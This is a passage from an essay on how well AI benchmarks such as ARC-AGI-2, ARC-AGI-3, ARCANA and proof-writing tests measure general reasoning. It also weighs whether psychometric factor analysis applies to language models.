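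The model that reportedly solved a 50-year-old math problem scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The two results came from very different set-ups, so they don't prove that abstraction scores and mathematical ability have little to do with each other. For the math problem, 64 subagents worked in parallel for just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, and the prompt included an instruction not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. In ARC's games, a single model played through a harness that discarded its earlier reasoning.

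GPT-5.6 had also scored at least 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so the contrast is mainly between solving problems set out in full and exploring an unknown environment. Judging the model by its ARC-AGI-3 score alone would have meant badly underestimating its mathematical ability, while its ARC-AGI-2 score would not have predicted its poor results on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The proof is also relevant to Gulliksen's question of whether coached pupils improve in their work outside the test. According to Scientific American, ChatGPT had already proved another 50-year-old conjecture.

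Flynn doubted that Dutch intelligence had risen by 21 points because he saw no accompanying cultural renaissance. His objection has less force against the gains in AI, because a model has found a proof that mathematicians had sought for half a century, which is the kind of achievement he was looking for. The model cannot have memorised the proof, since none existed.

Such proofs do not confirm that ARC scores in particular measure general ability. Mathematical research requires a great deal of knowledge, which ARC puzzles are designed not to require, so a model could have improved at mathematics by making better use of the literature. The mathematician Thomas Bloom praised the cycle double cover proof but criticised its lack of citations, which makes it harder to trace how much it draws on earlier work. Computers can also check many proofs automatically, and developers can use these checks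 in training, as they can with synthetic puzzles. Models might therefore have become good at both through separate training on each.

The proof also doesn't show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve. It is good evidence that an AI system can solve a hard, previously unsolved problem, but it cannot show how much of the rise from 3 to 96 percent on ARC-AGI-2 reflects the same ability.

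### ARCANA and other tests of reasoning

A closer test of the ability behind ARC scores would require the same reasoning with different material. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) tried this in *ARCANA* with 200 tasks based on analogies to real things, such as melting ice, gears, cats and Kepler's second law, though they kept ARC's format of coloured grids and example pairs. In one task, teal cells stand for ice, red for hot water and blue for cold water. Someone who recognises the scene can work out most of the rule, which is that ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the amount of cold water at the end equals the ice and hot water that went into it.

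Eighty undergraduates gave exactly the right grid in 58 percent of their attempts. Their results and those of three models look like this next to the ARC-AGI-2 scores from around the same time:

| | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARCANA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.9 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | 7 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that every model did worse than people, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro trailed people by about the same margin on ARC-AGI-2. Neither model seems to have lost much when new designers with different ideas wrote the rules. This is mild evidence that their ARC scores did not depend on knowing the habits of ARC's designers.

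That evidence is weaker because people had one attempt at each ARCANA task, whereas the models' scores count a task as solved if any of up to 12 attempts succeeded. With text prompts alone, GPT-5.2 solved only 38 percent. Claude's sharp drop may also be due to the test settings, since the researchers left each model at its default level of reasoning effort, while ARC Prize had tested Claude with long reasoning.

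The test gives people an advantage over the models that is unrelated to reasoning, because when several rules fitted the examples, the designers chose the one they considered most natural to humans. Another weakness is that one researcher graded all the answers alone. The models date from late 2025, so the paper's conclusion that such analogies remain an open problem for AI may already be out of date.

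Detective stories are much further from ARC in format. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapted a board game in which players read evidence piece by piece and explain in their own words what happened. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human players to about the top 5 percent. Around half the rise came with the switch to models that reason at length before answering, the same change that had brought o3's jump on ARC-AGI-1. One change in how models work therefore raised scores on two tests with different material and answer formats. However, the stories also require everyday knowledge, and developers were improving much else over those months.

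A model's results can also differ sharply between reasoning tests. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing, checking and repairing proofs in a bare logical notation that requires almost no knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5 percent on a well-known American mathematics competition, but it consistently placed in the bottom half on these proof tasks. On one proof-writing task it scored 6 percent, compared with 22 percent for o3.

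Some of this disagreement comes from tests that have become too easy. On MATH 500, a popular set of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91 percent and DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5 percent, but on another of the proof-writing tasks Gemini scored 94 percent and DeepSeek scored 49 percent. When most models score close to the maximum, a test can no longer show which of them reasons better. The same will be true of ARC-AGI-2 if the leading models all stay above 90 percent.

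### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

All these comparisons apply methods that psychologists developed for people. Benchmark designers often do not ask what their tests measure. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in 2025 and found, according to Zhu, that only 53.4 percent came with any evidence of construct validity and 16.0 percent reported uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing models.

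One objection to borrowing psychology's methods is that models are not a population in the usual sense. Psychologists sample people and generalise to the rest. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that models change so fast that a factor found one year may be gone the next. Krakauer adds that each model is designed to improve on its predecessors, that models train on overlapping text, and that developers optimise for known benchmarks. Any of these could make scores correlate without a common ability.

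The tests may also be unsuitable for AI. Psychologists took decades to assemble a set of tests broad enough to cover human abilities, and the *ADELE technical blog* argues that AI may need a different set, just as children need different tests from adults. One of the early studies found three factors and another found only one, a conflict the blog attributes partly to the lack of such a set. Familiar statistics can also mean something different for a model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least .965 between repeated runs of its questionnaire. In a person, such consistency would mean that memory, mood and circumstances had hardly affected the answers, but it is much less impressive in a model, which starts each conversation afresh.

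*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse, and that models influence which benchmarks people create. On this view, scores may rise steeply on several benchmarks at once because of how people build benchmarks.

The strongest reason for applying theories of human intelligence to AI is that there is no alternative. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) argues that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that the standard model of human abilities rests on more than a century of factor analysis. The paper uses that model's list of abilities to define what a general AI should be able to do. The list works well enough as a checklist, because a system that lacks memory or reasoning is less general whatever its internal structure. But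 a test that measures fluid reasoning in people may not measure it in a model. LeGris and colleagues found that how often models solved a puzzle was only loosely related to how often people solved it, which suggests that different things make puzzles hard for models and for people.

Factor analysis does not require that assumption. Burnell and colleagues note that scientists have long applied it to animals, and researchers don't expect a mouse's abilities to match the human list. They can likewise estimate the loadings from models' scores alone and leave open what the factors are. But then they can't call a factor fluid intelligence just because a similar test has a high loading on g in people.

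Zhu takes a more practical approach to the general factor by testing whether it predicts anything. For each of four benchmarks based on paid work or tool use, Zhu predicted a model's score from its average on the other eleven tests. The average accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and a version with three factors accounted for 81 percent. A buyer choosing a model could find such predictions useful without knowing whether one ability or many explain them. But the eleven tests included the other work-related benchmarks, and the models were released months apart, so the predictions were accurate partly because later models tend to score higher on all the tests. Zhu also leaves open whether the scores predict how well models do real professional work.
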